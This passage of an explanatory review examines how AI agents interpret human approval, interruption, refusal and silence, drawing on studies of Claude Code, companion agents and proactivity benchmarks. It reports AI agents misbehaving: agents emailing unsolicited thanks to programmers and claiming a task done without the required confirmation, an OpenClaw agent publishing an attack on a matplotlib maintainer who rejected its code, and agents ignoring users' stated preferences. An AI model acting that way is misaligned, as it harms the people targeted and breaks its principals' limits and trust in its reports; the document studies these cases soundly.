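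Participants may also have learned little from being asked to confirm in this task. They were playing a fictional employee and had just given the chatbot the details it needed. They wanted it to submit the form, and a wrong date would have had no consequences for them. The confirming version asked everyone to check the details at the same point, so its question was no evidence that it could tell a risky trip from a routine one.

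### An email that nobody reviewed

People object more strongly when an agent contacts someone they know. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the program behind most of the agents on Moltbook, for five everyday tasks and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
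| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been risky or confusing, although they knew the message would go to a test account and not to a real professor. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a review in case there was something to add or leave out.

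Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which is dissatisfaction that an agent acted without authorisation even though the user thinks it did the job well. If they are right, agents will still need to ask before acting even as their work improves. A confirmation request would let the student make the final decision, and could come across as deference even from an agent that writes excellent emails.

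The email is imperfect evidence for delegation regret. The students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect the email's quality. The schedule is a clearer example. Eight students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file to their folder without telling them, although they generally considered the schedule a success. They objected mainly to not being told, so a notice might have been enough.

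Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They point out that the assignment check had higher stakes than the email but received ratings similar to those of the low-stakes tasks. But OpenClaw only identified the file and left the student to submit it, so the two tasks also differed in whether the agent acted or advised. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, and that every student did the tasks in the same order.

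The students wanted OpenClaw to ask them about the email, but the study does not show that asking would have raised their trust, because no group used a version that asked first. In the group chats, people had about as much trust in an agent that never asked as in one that always did. The reactions may have differed because Zhang and colleagues explained beforehand what the agent would do alone and what participants would still control. The students received no comparable explanation of OpenClaw's limits. If surprise was part of the problem, an agent could prevent some regret by stating in advance which actions it will take without asking.

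People can also want to approve an action without distrusting the agent. A shop owner might ask to see every letter the agent writes to a bereaved customer, even if it has never written a bad one. So how often people want to be asked is a poor measure of how much they trust an agent.

### Sincerity and a robot called autonomous

When people see deference or care in an agent's confirmation request, they are treating the request as sincere. Their beliefs about the agent's autonomy may influence whether they do so. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026), 33 people visited a house where the humanoid robot Pepper asked them to show identification and fill a cat's bowls, then invited them to solve a Sudoku and to dance.

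The researchers told 16 participants that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, an experimenter controlled it from another room for both groups. To convince the second group, the researchers showed them the control room and had the controller come to adjust the robot before each task.

| Average rating of the robot | Described as autonomous | Described as remotely controlled | p-value |
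|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.038 |
| Capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.144 |
| Reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.347 |
| Ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.942 |

Participants rated the supposedly autonomous robot as more sincere, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other three dimensions of trust or in how warm they found the robot. They were about equally willing to do what it asked. For example, 13 of the 16 people in the first group and 12 of the 17 in the second showed their identification.

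The evidence for a difference in sincerity is weak. Fallahi and colleagues tested four dimensions of trust, and a simple correction for four tests raises the p-value from 0.038 to about 0.15. The group that thought a person was in control was also more conscientious to begin with (p = 0.014). With only 33 people, the experiment could have missed moderate effects on the other dimensions, where average scores were also higher for the autonomous description. The experiment therefore can't establish that autonomy affects only sincerity.

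If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have thought that an autonomous robot meant what it said, as a person would. They may also have thought that a remotely controlled robot speaks for someone else. When Pepper invites a person to dance while a controller sits in the next room, the invitation seems to come from the controller, who may have no interest in dancing. If the robot is described as autonomous, a high sincerity rating could mean only that participants did not suspect anyone of speaking through it. The researchers didn't measure how much mind people attributed to Pepper, so they could not distinguish these explanations.

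On either explanation, the participants were wrong about Pepper. The experimenters supplied its words in both groups, so the higher rating came from how the robot was described. A company could probably make an agent's thanks or questions seem more sincere just by advertising it as autonomous.

### Whose caution a request shows

People can make a similar mistake about confirmation requests. In the group-chat experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages, GPT-4o checked them for sensitive content, and the surrounding software held back any that GPT-4o flagged. The model that wrote the messages had no part in the decision to stop, and a message that mentioned a family problem would have been sent if the software had not held it back. A participant might still have thought that the agent realised what it was about to reveal and considerately stopped to ask.

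If a setting forces an agent to ask before every action, its requests are weak evidence of deference. They show that somebody configured the agent to wait for approval, and may also show that this person is careful, but they reveal little about what the agent would do with the setting turned off. If the agent chooses when to ask, its requests are better evidence of its judgment. However, the user then depends on that judgment for the agent to ask before dangerous actions.

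The result with Pepper suggests that people might find a request more sincere if they think the agent chose to make it than if they think its software required it. None of these experiments compared the two, though the comparison would matter in practice because the required request can be safer even if it seems less considerate. If the shop's agent asks about an 80-euro refund because the owner set a limit of 50, the question shows that the limit works, but it isn't evidence that the agent will notice when it is about to send 40 euros to the wrong customer.

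## How agents read approval, interruption, refusal and silence

An agent's autonomy also affects how many signals it receives from people. Suppose the shop's agent writes 40 messages to customers in a day. If the owner reviews each one before it is sent, the agent gets 40 answers, and a rejection clearly applies to one message. If the agent sends them without review, it may get only the word "fine" in the evening. The owner may have read all 40 messages and liked them, skimmed three, or just wanted to go home. An agent that works longer between replies from people therefore has to infer more from each one.

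Programming agents already work with few signals from users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A typical session had about four user messages, each of which set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. The agent made most of the detailed choices without feedback on each one.

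Silence is also weaker evidence of approval when supervision is loose. Suppose an owner would object to 10% of messages and never stops one they like. If they watch closely and stop 80% of the messages they object to, silence lowers the chance of an objection to (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If they check only one message in ten, and so stop 8% of the objectionable ones, silence lowers it only to about 9%. An agent that treats silence as approval in both cases will be overconfident in the second.

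### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

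Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they can decline one without interrupting the agent. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, automatic approval shows growing trust, and interruptions show that people are still paying attention.

However, the rise in interruptions may partly reflect longer turns. In Anthropic's later study, a message from someone with little expertise in the task set off about five actions, while one from an expert set off about 12. Expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but these figures can illustrate how turn length affects the interruption rate. If new users interrupt 5% of turns and their turns average five actions, they interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and their turns average 12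 actions, they interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions. People could therefore interrupt a larger share of turns but interrupt less often per action.

User selection is another possible explanation. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped using it. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations.

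Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and found that people interrupt more often when tasks are complex. Fewer interventions can mean that the agent has improved and there is less to correct. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test with simulated users, better-performing programming agents drew fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

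### When approval becomes a habit

People may also turn on automatic approval because they are tired of being asked. Newer figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) support this explanation. Users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Because users reject plans much more often, an agent can learn more about what its user wants from an approved plan than from an approved command.

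Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures suggest that a person's approval can be weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and that people approve 97% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, the chance that a command is dangerous falls only from 1% to about 0.9% once it has been approved. The testers had none of their own files at risk, though, so people working on real projects may be more careful.

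The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but trust could also cause it, because fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless. Fatigue alone would not explain why experienced users interrupt more. Both may be true of the same person, who stops reading individual commands but still watches the overall direction of the work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces most permission requests. A session without these requests is now weaker evidence that the user trusts the agent, because the user may never have changed the setting. The August figures cover approvals but not interruptions, so they don't show whether the 9% interruption rate has changed.

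An agent may learn more from a change in someone's habits than from the habits themselves, because company rules may dictate those habits. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* gives the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but starts reviewing those edits after repeated errors. The new reviews may signal that the developer trusts the agent less.

An agent, or the software around it, can also misjudge what an approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the automated check let harmful actions through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as permission.

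### What people mean when they step in

An interruption shows that the user wants the agent to stop, but not why. In Anthropic's February analysis, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. An agent that treated every interruption as criticism would misread many of them.

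A user's next message after an interruption may not explain it either. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, includes a user who asked an agent to update the README file describing a project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word, so the agent could find its mistake only by comparing the request with what it had been doing when interrupted.

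Researchers face the same problem when they classify these messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, sorts pushback into correcting the agent, rejecting its work, interrupting it and redirecting it. It instructs the classifier to consider what the agent had just done and not to rely on tone alone. A question that expresses doubt about one of the agent's choices counts as a correction, even if it is polite, but a request for an explanation does not. If the shop's owner asks "Why did you offer this customer ten euros?", the agent has to decide whether the owner is curious or objecting.

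Agents still perform much worse when they have to work from such messages. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gave agents programming tasks through a simulated user who began with incomplete instructions, added requirements gradually and criticised the results. The strongest models solved about half as many tasks as they did with full instructions at the start. An agent that works well alone may therefore be much worse at following a person who explains things piece by piece.

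An agent can get more signals by asking. Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

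### From a timer to a message

A programming agent usually hears from its user within minutes, but a companion or personal assistant may go days without a message and still have to decide whether to write. *A Life of Its Own* combines the interviews mentioned earlier with people who built companion agents and a review of twelve open-source projects, including four companion systems and four assistants. Feng and colleagues read the projects' code, prompts and documentation but did not run the systems, so their findings concern the agents' design, not their behavior.

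The two kinds of system work in much the same way. First, a timer or a period of silence triggers the language model. The model then decides whether there is a reason to contact the user, and may propose a message. In some systems, ordinary program code determines whether the message is sent, and the model cannot override it. In others, the model itself decides, following an instruction in its prompt.

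In Miru, a companion, the model proposes to speak, and code checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering anything. Sentient, an assistant, holds back notifications during quiet hours. The companion N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. By contrast, the assistant GAIA relies on a prompt that tells the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, and no code enforces this.

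Another companion project, dylan-heartbeat, normally sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone. To stay silent, the model has to produce a specific marker that means "no action".

An unwanted message at midnight would therefore have different causes in different systems. In Sentient, the developers' checks would have missed a case. In GAIA, the model would have failed to follow its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, the system could have sent the message while working as designed. The user could not tell from the message which of these had happened.

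A model that usually follows an instruction in its prompt may still eventually fail to follow it. If it followed the instruction 98% of the time, and each occasion were independent, the chance of it doing so 50 times in a row would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. A check written in code can also contain mistakes, but one that works gives the same result every time.

The systems also treat silence differently. Miru's prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. While the app is running, it adjusts its estimates of its own mood and the user's mood as the absence grows, and a long silence can lead it to send a light greeting. The companion pulse gives its model the time since the user's last message, so that the model does not answer an old message as if the conversation had only paused. The assistants Sentient and OpenClaw use idle time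 for tasks such as tidying their stored memories.

Suppose a user spends a week in hospital without writing. Sentient would treat the week as time for maintenance, while Miru's prompt encourages its model to interpret the silence as a message about the relationship. Miru's interpretation is riskier because the silence has many possible causes unrelated to the agent. That interpretation can also affect what the agent does next, and the user may not know that the agent has drawn any conclusion.

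### A user replies "maybe later"

Refusals have equally different effects. Feng and colleagues describe how four of the systems handle them.

| System | Purpose | Effect of a refusal | What puts the refusal into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | The next invitation to a mini-game comes after a longer wait | Code |
| Leon | Assistant | Similar suggestions become rarer, with longer waits between them | Code, after a model has classified the reply as a refusal |
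| GAIA | Assistant | The model should not repeat the offer | An instruction in the prompt |
| Miru | Companion | The response becomes part of a record of the relationship | The model's later use of that record |

Suppose an agent offers to help plan a birthday party and the user replies "maybe later". The user might want a reminder after lunch, or might be politely declining for good.

In Leon, a model decides whether the reply is a refusal, and the code reliably enforces that decision even when it is wrong. If the model treats the reply as a refusal, Leon will make fewer such suggestions, and a user who wanted a reminder may not get one. Otherwise, a user who meant "no" may soon get the same offer again. Feng and colleagues point out that Leon could misread the reply in either direction.

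GAIA's model would have to judge whether the user had declined, and then follow the instruction not to repeat the offer. If it didn't comply, it could repeat the offer even after a clear "no". In N.E.K.O, a misunderstanding would probably do less harm. If the user said "maybe later" to a mini-game and the program counted this as a refusal, it would only delay the next invitation. But this rule covers only invitations to mini-games.

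How Miru treats the reply could have the longest-lasting effect. Its model might record that the user is busy or keeping a distance, and either note could influence how Miru approaches the user months later. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows these notes to the user, so the user may have no chance to correct them.

Whether an agent is a companion or an assistant does not determine how firmly a user's refusal binds it. N.E.K.O, a companion, enforces some refusals in code, while GAIA, an assistant, relies on a prompt. Feng and colleagues chose projects for variety, so their sample cannot show how common each design is, and commercial companions may work differently. The researchers recommend that developers store refusals as fixed rules that users can inspect.

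Fixed rules can be too broad, however. A user who declines party planning on a busy Monday may still want help with it on Saturday. *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that uses sensors to follow its user's surroundings, is designed to apply a refusal only in the situation where the user gave it. If a user says they don't care about the bus schedule at a particular stop, a language model turns this into a rule that applies only when the user is passing by that stop, so the user can still get bus information elsewhere. But the model has to infer which details of the situation mattered, and the user might have meant all buses, or only that morning's.

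An agent could also ask the user whether "maybe later" means today or never. Asking would settle the matter but interrupt the user again.

### An early experiment on judging human teammates

Researchers were asking how a machine should interpret a person's behaviour before language-model agents were common. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) looked for cues that would help an artificial teammate judge whether a person could do a task and whether they would.

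They based their approach on a three-part model of trust between people. Ability is having the necessary skills, benevolence is wanting to do good to the other party, and integrity is keeping to principles that the other party accepts. A machine has to infer these qualities from behaviour. Completing tasks successfully suggests ability, helping a teammate suggests benevolence, and keeping promises suggests integrity.

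In an online experiment at Delft University of Technology, 54 people worked with simple artificial agents to collect products in a two-dimensional supermarket. The researchers compared logs of participants' actions with their overall success and with how trustworthy they said they had been. Cues of all three qualities were related to trustworthiness, but participants' playing strategy and weighing of costs and benefits mattered most.

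This is a reason not to judge someone's character by a refusal. A player who ignores an agent's request for help may be willing to help but think that crossing the supermarket would take too long. The shop's owner might leave a question about a two-euro refund unanswered because it isn't worth the time. An agent that took the silence as a sign of unreliability, or as permission, would make the same kind of mistake.

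The evidence is limited because the researchers had no independent measure of how trustworthy each person was. They also note that benevolence takes time to develop, so it is hard to observe in a first meeting. The experiment was an early step towards agents that judge how trustworthy people are, and its agents were far simpler than today's.

### Tests of when to speak and how far to go

More recent tests measure whether agents make good decisions about interrupting people. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* introduces Proactivity-Gym, in which agents assist simulated users for seven to ten simulated days. The users differ in how far they want the agent to go with each task. The agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or act without asking.

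The researchers tested 23 combinations of model and surrounding software. Claude Opus 5 did best, but matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time, and the other models scored between 39% and 51%. Picking one of the three options at random would match about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% on putting urgent work first and postponing competing tasks, and every other model scored below 20%. The main tests switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and did not include the GPT-6 models. More reasoning improved the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's work, but its scores for respecting users' preferences levelled off.

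Ignoring a stated preference can reduce trust in an agent even when its work is good. In a related study, 30 people read logs of agents at work. In one log, a user of a language-learning app told the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asked on the second day, but on the fourth it added a session without asking. The session was correct and caused no conflict. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after lapses like this and rose by 1.27 when the agent returned to the user's preferred behaviour. Participants judged someone else's agent, so their reactions to their own might be stronger or weaker.

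AI judges were much less sensitive to such lapses. They rated Claude Opus 5 as highly trustworthy even though it often overstepped or fell short of what the user wanted. Developers who use AI judges to evaluate their agents could therefore miss a problem that people notice immediately.

Asking more questions is not a complete solution, because some are a waste of the user's time. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured how often agents ask separately from how well they ask. Each question costs the user one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable:

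*cost of a question* = 1 + *difficulty* + *avoidability*

Suppose the shop's agent asks whether a customer would accept a blue vase instead of a green one, a question only the customer can answer. If the question scores 0.1 for both difficulty and avoidability, its total burden is 1.2 units. A question asking for an address already in the order may be just as easy to read but score 0.9 for avoidability, making its total burden 2 units. When two professional annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher burden more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference.

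Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting agents to three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% and preserved 94% of the agents' average task score. But agents could do much of the work without asking anything, and they kept only 80% of the improvement that came from asking. With a limit of one question, they kept 49%.

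Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. As with GAIA's instruction not to repeat an offer, a request in the prompt was less effective than a limit the software enforced.

The models also differed greatly in how useful their questions were. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 percentage points over not asking at all, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. So an agent that asks many questions may not be learning much about what its user wants.

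Zhang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked each planned question against a record of everything the user had said. This reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13% with little loss in performance. Without the record, the same check made the agents' questions less valuable. The record kept the user's exact words separate from facts the agent had looked up, so that the agent would not confuse the two, for instance by assuming that a customer wants a larger size because it is in stock.

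Agents also have to choose the right moment to speak. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), GPT-6 gave complete answers slightly more often than a specialised system in one of two conditions. The specialised system, which decides separately when to speak and what to say, did better on a score that also rewards timeliness. It began responding in about a second, while the three commercial systems in the comparison took about 15 to 20 seconds.

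How much a delay matters depends on the person. In a 20-person study of the assistant *Pro²Assist* (2026), one participant who had done the task before disliked waiting for instructions on a short, simple step. A beginner might have welcomed the same instructions at the same moment. An agent that detects only that someone ignored its advice may not be able to tell whether the advice was wrong or late.

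An agent's decisions to stay silent are harder to evaluate because users rarely see them. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers who call an agent proactive should report how often it chose to stay silent and whether feedback changed what it later raised. Otherwise, an agent that learned from a refusal could look the same as one that happened to have nothing to say.

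Agents can also ask too little. In a shopping task, Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated customer about seven requirements that the opening request left out, such as a dietary need or a price limit. Even with no limit on questions, the agents discovered only 31.1% of these requirements. The customers revealed them only when asked, so an agent that took their silence to mean they had no preference would often buy the wrong thing.

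Real customers may be more forthcoming, which can change the best strategy. When simulated users revealed only what the agent asked about, checking GPT-6 Astra's questions against memory and allowing at most one raised its score by 11.7 points. When the users followed the tests' original instructions, the same method lowered it by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues say neither kind of simulated user is known to be more realistic.

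## Thanks, accusations and apologies sent on an agent's own initiative

Some agents contact people who never asked to hear from them. In December 2025, agents in a public experiment emailed thanks to well-known programmers, several of whom took offence. In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code, and later apologised. Both times, people argued about how much a human was responsible for the messages.

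That argument mixes up who set the goal, who chose the act and who wrote the words. If the shop's owner asks a chatbot to word an apology to one customer, the owner has set the goal and chosen the act, and the chatbot has only written the words. If the owner tells an agent to keep customers happy and the agent decides to apologise to that customer, the owner has set only the goal. The customer may read the same sentence in both cases, but in the second case no person thought of them.

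Most experiments on AI-written messages vary who wrote the words. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 399 people, who imagined that someone had thanked them, apologised, blamed them or bragged. Some messages carried a label saying that AI had helped write them. The label made senders seem less warm when they thanked or apologised, but not when they blamed or bragged.

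To explain this, Khadpe and colleagues measured how much an apology or an accusation reveals about its sender. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person (*w*) and a cold person (*c*) would be to communicate that way:

*evidence of warmth* = *w*/(*w* + *c*)

A score of 0.5 means people learn nothing from the message. Suppose an apology without a label gets ratings of 8 and 2, for a score of 0.80, and the same apology with a label gets 7 and 4, for a score of 0.64. The labelled apology is still evidence of warmth, but it is weaker. Khadpe and colleagues found this weakening both for apologies as evidence of warmth and for blame as evidence of coldness.

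In these scenarios a person had always decided to send the message, and that decision can matter a lot. Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI in personal communication as a sign of effort. One almost cried on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few found the practice insincere. Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) also looked for effort but were harsher. They often saw the use of AI as a lack of effort and called it inappropriate for thanks and apologies.

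When an agent decides to send a message and also writes it, the recipient sees no sign of human effort in either the decision or the words. Khadpe and colleagues did not test this case, but if their explanation extends to it, an agent's unprompted thanks should score about 0.5, meaning that it is no evidence for or against warmth. Some people who received such thanks were much angrier than this explanation predicts.

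### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the American non-profit Sage, gives a group of agents computers, a shared chat and a goal. On 22 December 2025, an organiser told its ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and said that an act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. The message, which appears on the project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), did not mention email or programmers, so the agents' decision to email programmers was their own.

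In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructs one case from the project's logs. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 chose Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, for its third act of kindness that day. It found his address in the public record of a change to Go's code. Over about six minutes it entered the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of praise, then clicked Send. The organisers had asked for proof that people appreciated each act, but the agent declared this one complete after checking only that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59.

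The logs are good evidence that the agent chose Pike and wrote the email. The wider story is less certain. According to AI Digest, the agents sent hundreds of such emails and had one confirmed warm reply by Christmas Day, from Laurie Blake, who runs a chair-caning business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that part of the page, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. It also lists the first complaints out of order, so readers can't tell from it whether the agents kept sending emails after someone had objected.

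Pike replied on Bluesky with a string of obscenities. He accused the people behind AI of harming the planet and society, yet finding time to "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". He directed his anger at these people and treated the email as something they had made a machine send, although none of them had picked him or read it. The email had praised him for removing complexity, and he seems to have been insulted partly because such huge systems had produced it.

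Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey complains that the message used poorly understood sources "to express an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever". He spends the rest of the piece sarcastically thanking the AI industry for lost jobs, higher energy bills and worse customer service. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this.

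These are different objections, and human approval would not have answered them all. Willison mainly objected that the organisers let agents email strangers without review, because he thinks a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. An organiser could have met that objection by reading and approving each email, but Hickey could still have said that nobody felt the gratitude. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, objects to promotional emails sent on human instructions, where someone tells an AI to find hundreds of recipients and customise a message for each. Sloan considers these worse than ordinary mass mailings because they are "fundamentally dishonest".

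The anger also makes more sense if recipients were judging the decision to let agents write to strangers, and not the thanks. In Khadpe and colleagues' terms, a thank-you that no person chose to send scores about 0.5, but allowing software to send hundreds of them may look more typical of inconsiderate people than considerate ones. Even a friendly message can then count against the organisers. Willison also saw people attack Anthropic because the email bore the name Claude Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

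Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, responded that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. The organisers now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and later extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub, where many programmers share their work. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little time, but acknowledged that the change should probably have come sooner. In November, the project had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most of the emails contained errors. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith also defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

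The ban was only an instruction in a prompt. Disabling the agents' email accounts would not have been enough on its own, because agents with a web browser could open free accounts elsewhere. Willison had first thought the organisers should have disabled the accounts instead of relying on an instruction.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The agent in the February case called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the program behind most agents on Moltbook. It proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. His blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer preparing it than the change itself would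 have taken him. The maintainers later decided the improvement was not worth making.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder." The post opened by claiming that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent then published an apology, but the first post stayed online.

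About a week after the attack, a person came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The public record covers some of the story but not this denial.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh rejected the code, and the agent's account linked to the attack | Public posts on GitHub and the agent's blog |
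| The agent's account published an apology and left the attack online | Public posts |
| The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack after 8 | Activity data that Shambaugh collected |
| The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words | The operator's word |
| The operator neither ordered nor read the attack beforehand | The operator's word |
| The operator told the agent to "act more professional" only after the attack | The operator's word, and a confused comment from the agent's account |

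The agent's comment adds little support, because the operator could also post through its accounts. The same comment indicates that the agent had deployed itself. Even the operator's statement is unclear where it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing.

The activity data, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces with Shambaugh's analysis, are evidence that software was running through the night, but like the timing of posts on Moltbook, they cannot rule out a short message from a person. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He favours the first explanation partly because the agent produced long, researched posts too quickly for a human, apologised, and attacked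 nobody else. The speed is evidence that software wrote the posts, but not that it did so without instruction.

If the operator's account is true, a person still shaped what the agent did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, blog often and document its dealings on GitHub, so its instructions covered writing publicly about the rejection. The agent added the attack on a named person. When it reported other people's comments, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which removed a chance for a person to stop it.

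The agent's personality file also encouraged confrontation. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to push back and not be intimidated by people, although it also had a rule against being an asshole. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, and the agent may have written some of them, since OpenClaw agents can edit this file. Shambaugh thinks the file was probably a mixture of the operator's lines and the agent's, and stresses how ordinary it was. It contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

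Shambaugh writes that, because he knew an agent had written the attack, he understood it was not the work of an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. This fits Khadpe and colleagues' finding that blame is weaker evidence of coldness when AI helped to write it. But an accusation can damage someone's reputation even without malice. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His count was informal, but it is consistent with studies cited by Khadpe and colleagues, in which arguments labelled as AI-generated were as persuasive as human ones, even though people trusted the source less.

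### Two apologies for one attack

An apology usually admits fault and implies that the person will try not to repeat it. The agent's apology is hard to interpret this way because, according to its personality file, it started each session afresh and its files were its memory. A resolution to behave better could therefore affect later sessions only if the agent or the operator saved it. It is unclear from the public posts whether either did.

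The apology was also less clearly the agent's own choice than the attack was. The operator says that after the agent reported the negative reactions, they sent it a five-word instruction to be more professional. If the apology followed that message, the operator had at least prompted the change of tone, and people who thought the agent had reconsidered may have been seeing the effect of the instruction.

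The operator apologised too, writing "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator could have stopped the agent but had let it run for six days after the attack, and remained anonymous. Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. So an apology can be weak evidence of regret even when a person chose to make it and wrote every word.

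### A companion that looked up a school

People can also welcome messages and acts they did not request. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience before they began, but all had set up features such as memory files, scheduled wake-ups or tools, so they knew more than most users about why their agents acted.

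One interviewee, P10, had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked. She took the search as an attempt to find out what had once attracted her to the school, and was deeply moved. The interviewer asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the behaviour would change her feelings. She said no, because the wake-up was programmed but what the agent did next was "something he decided at that moment".

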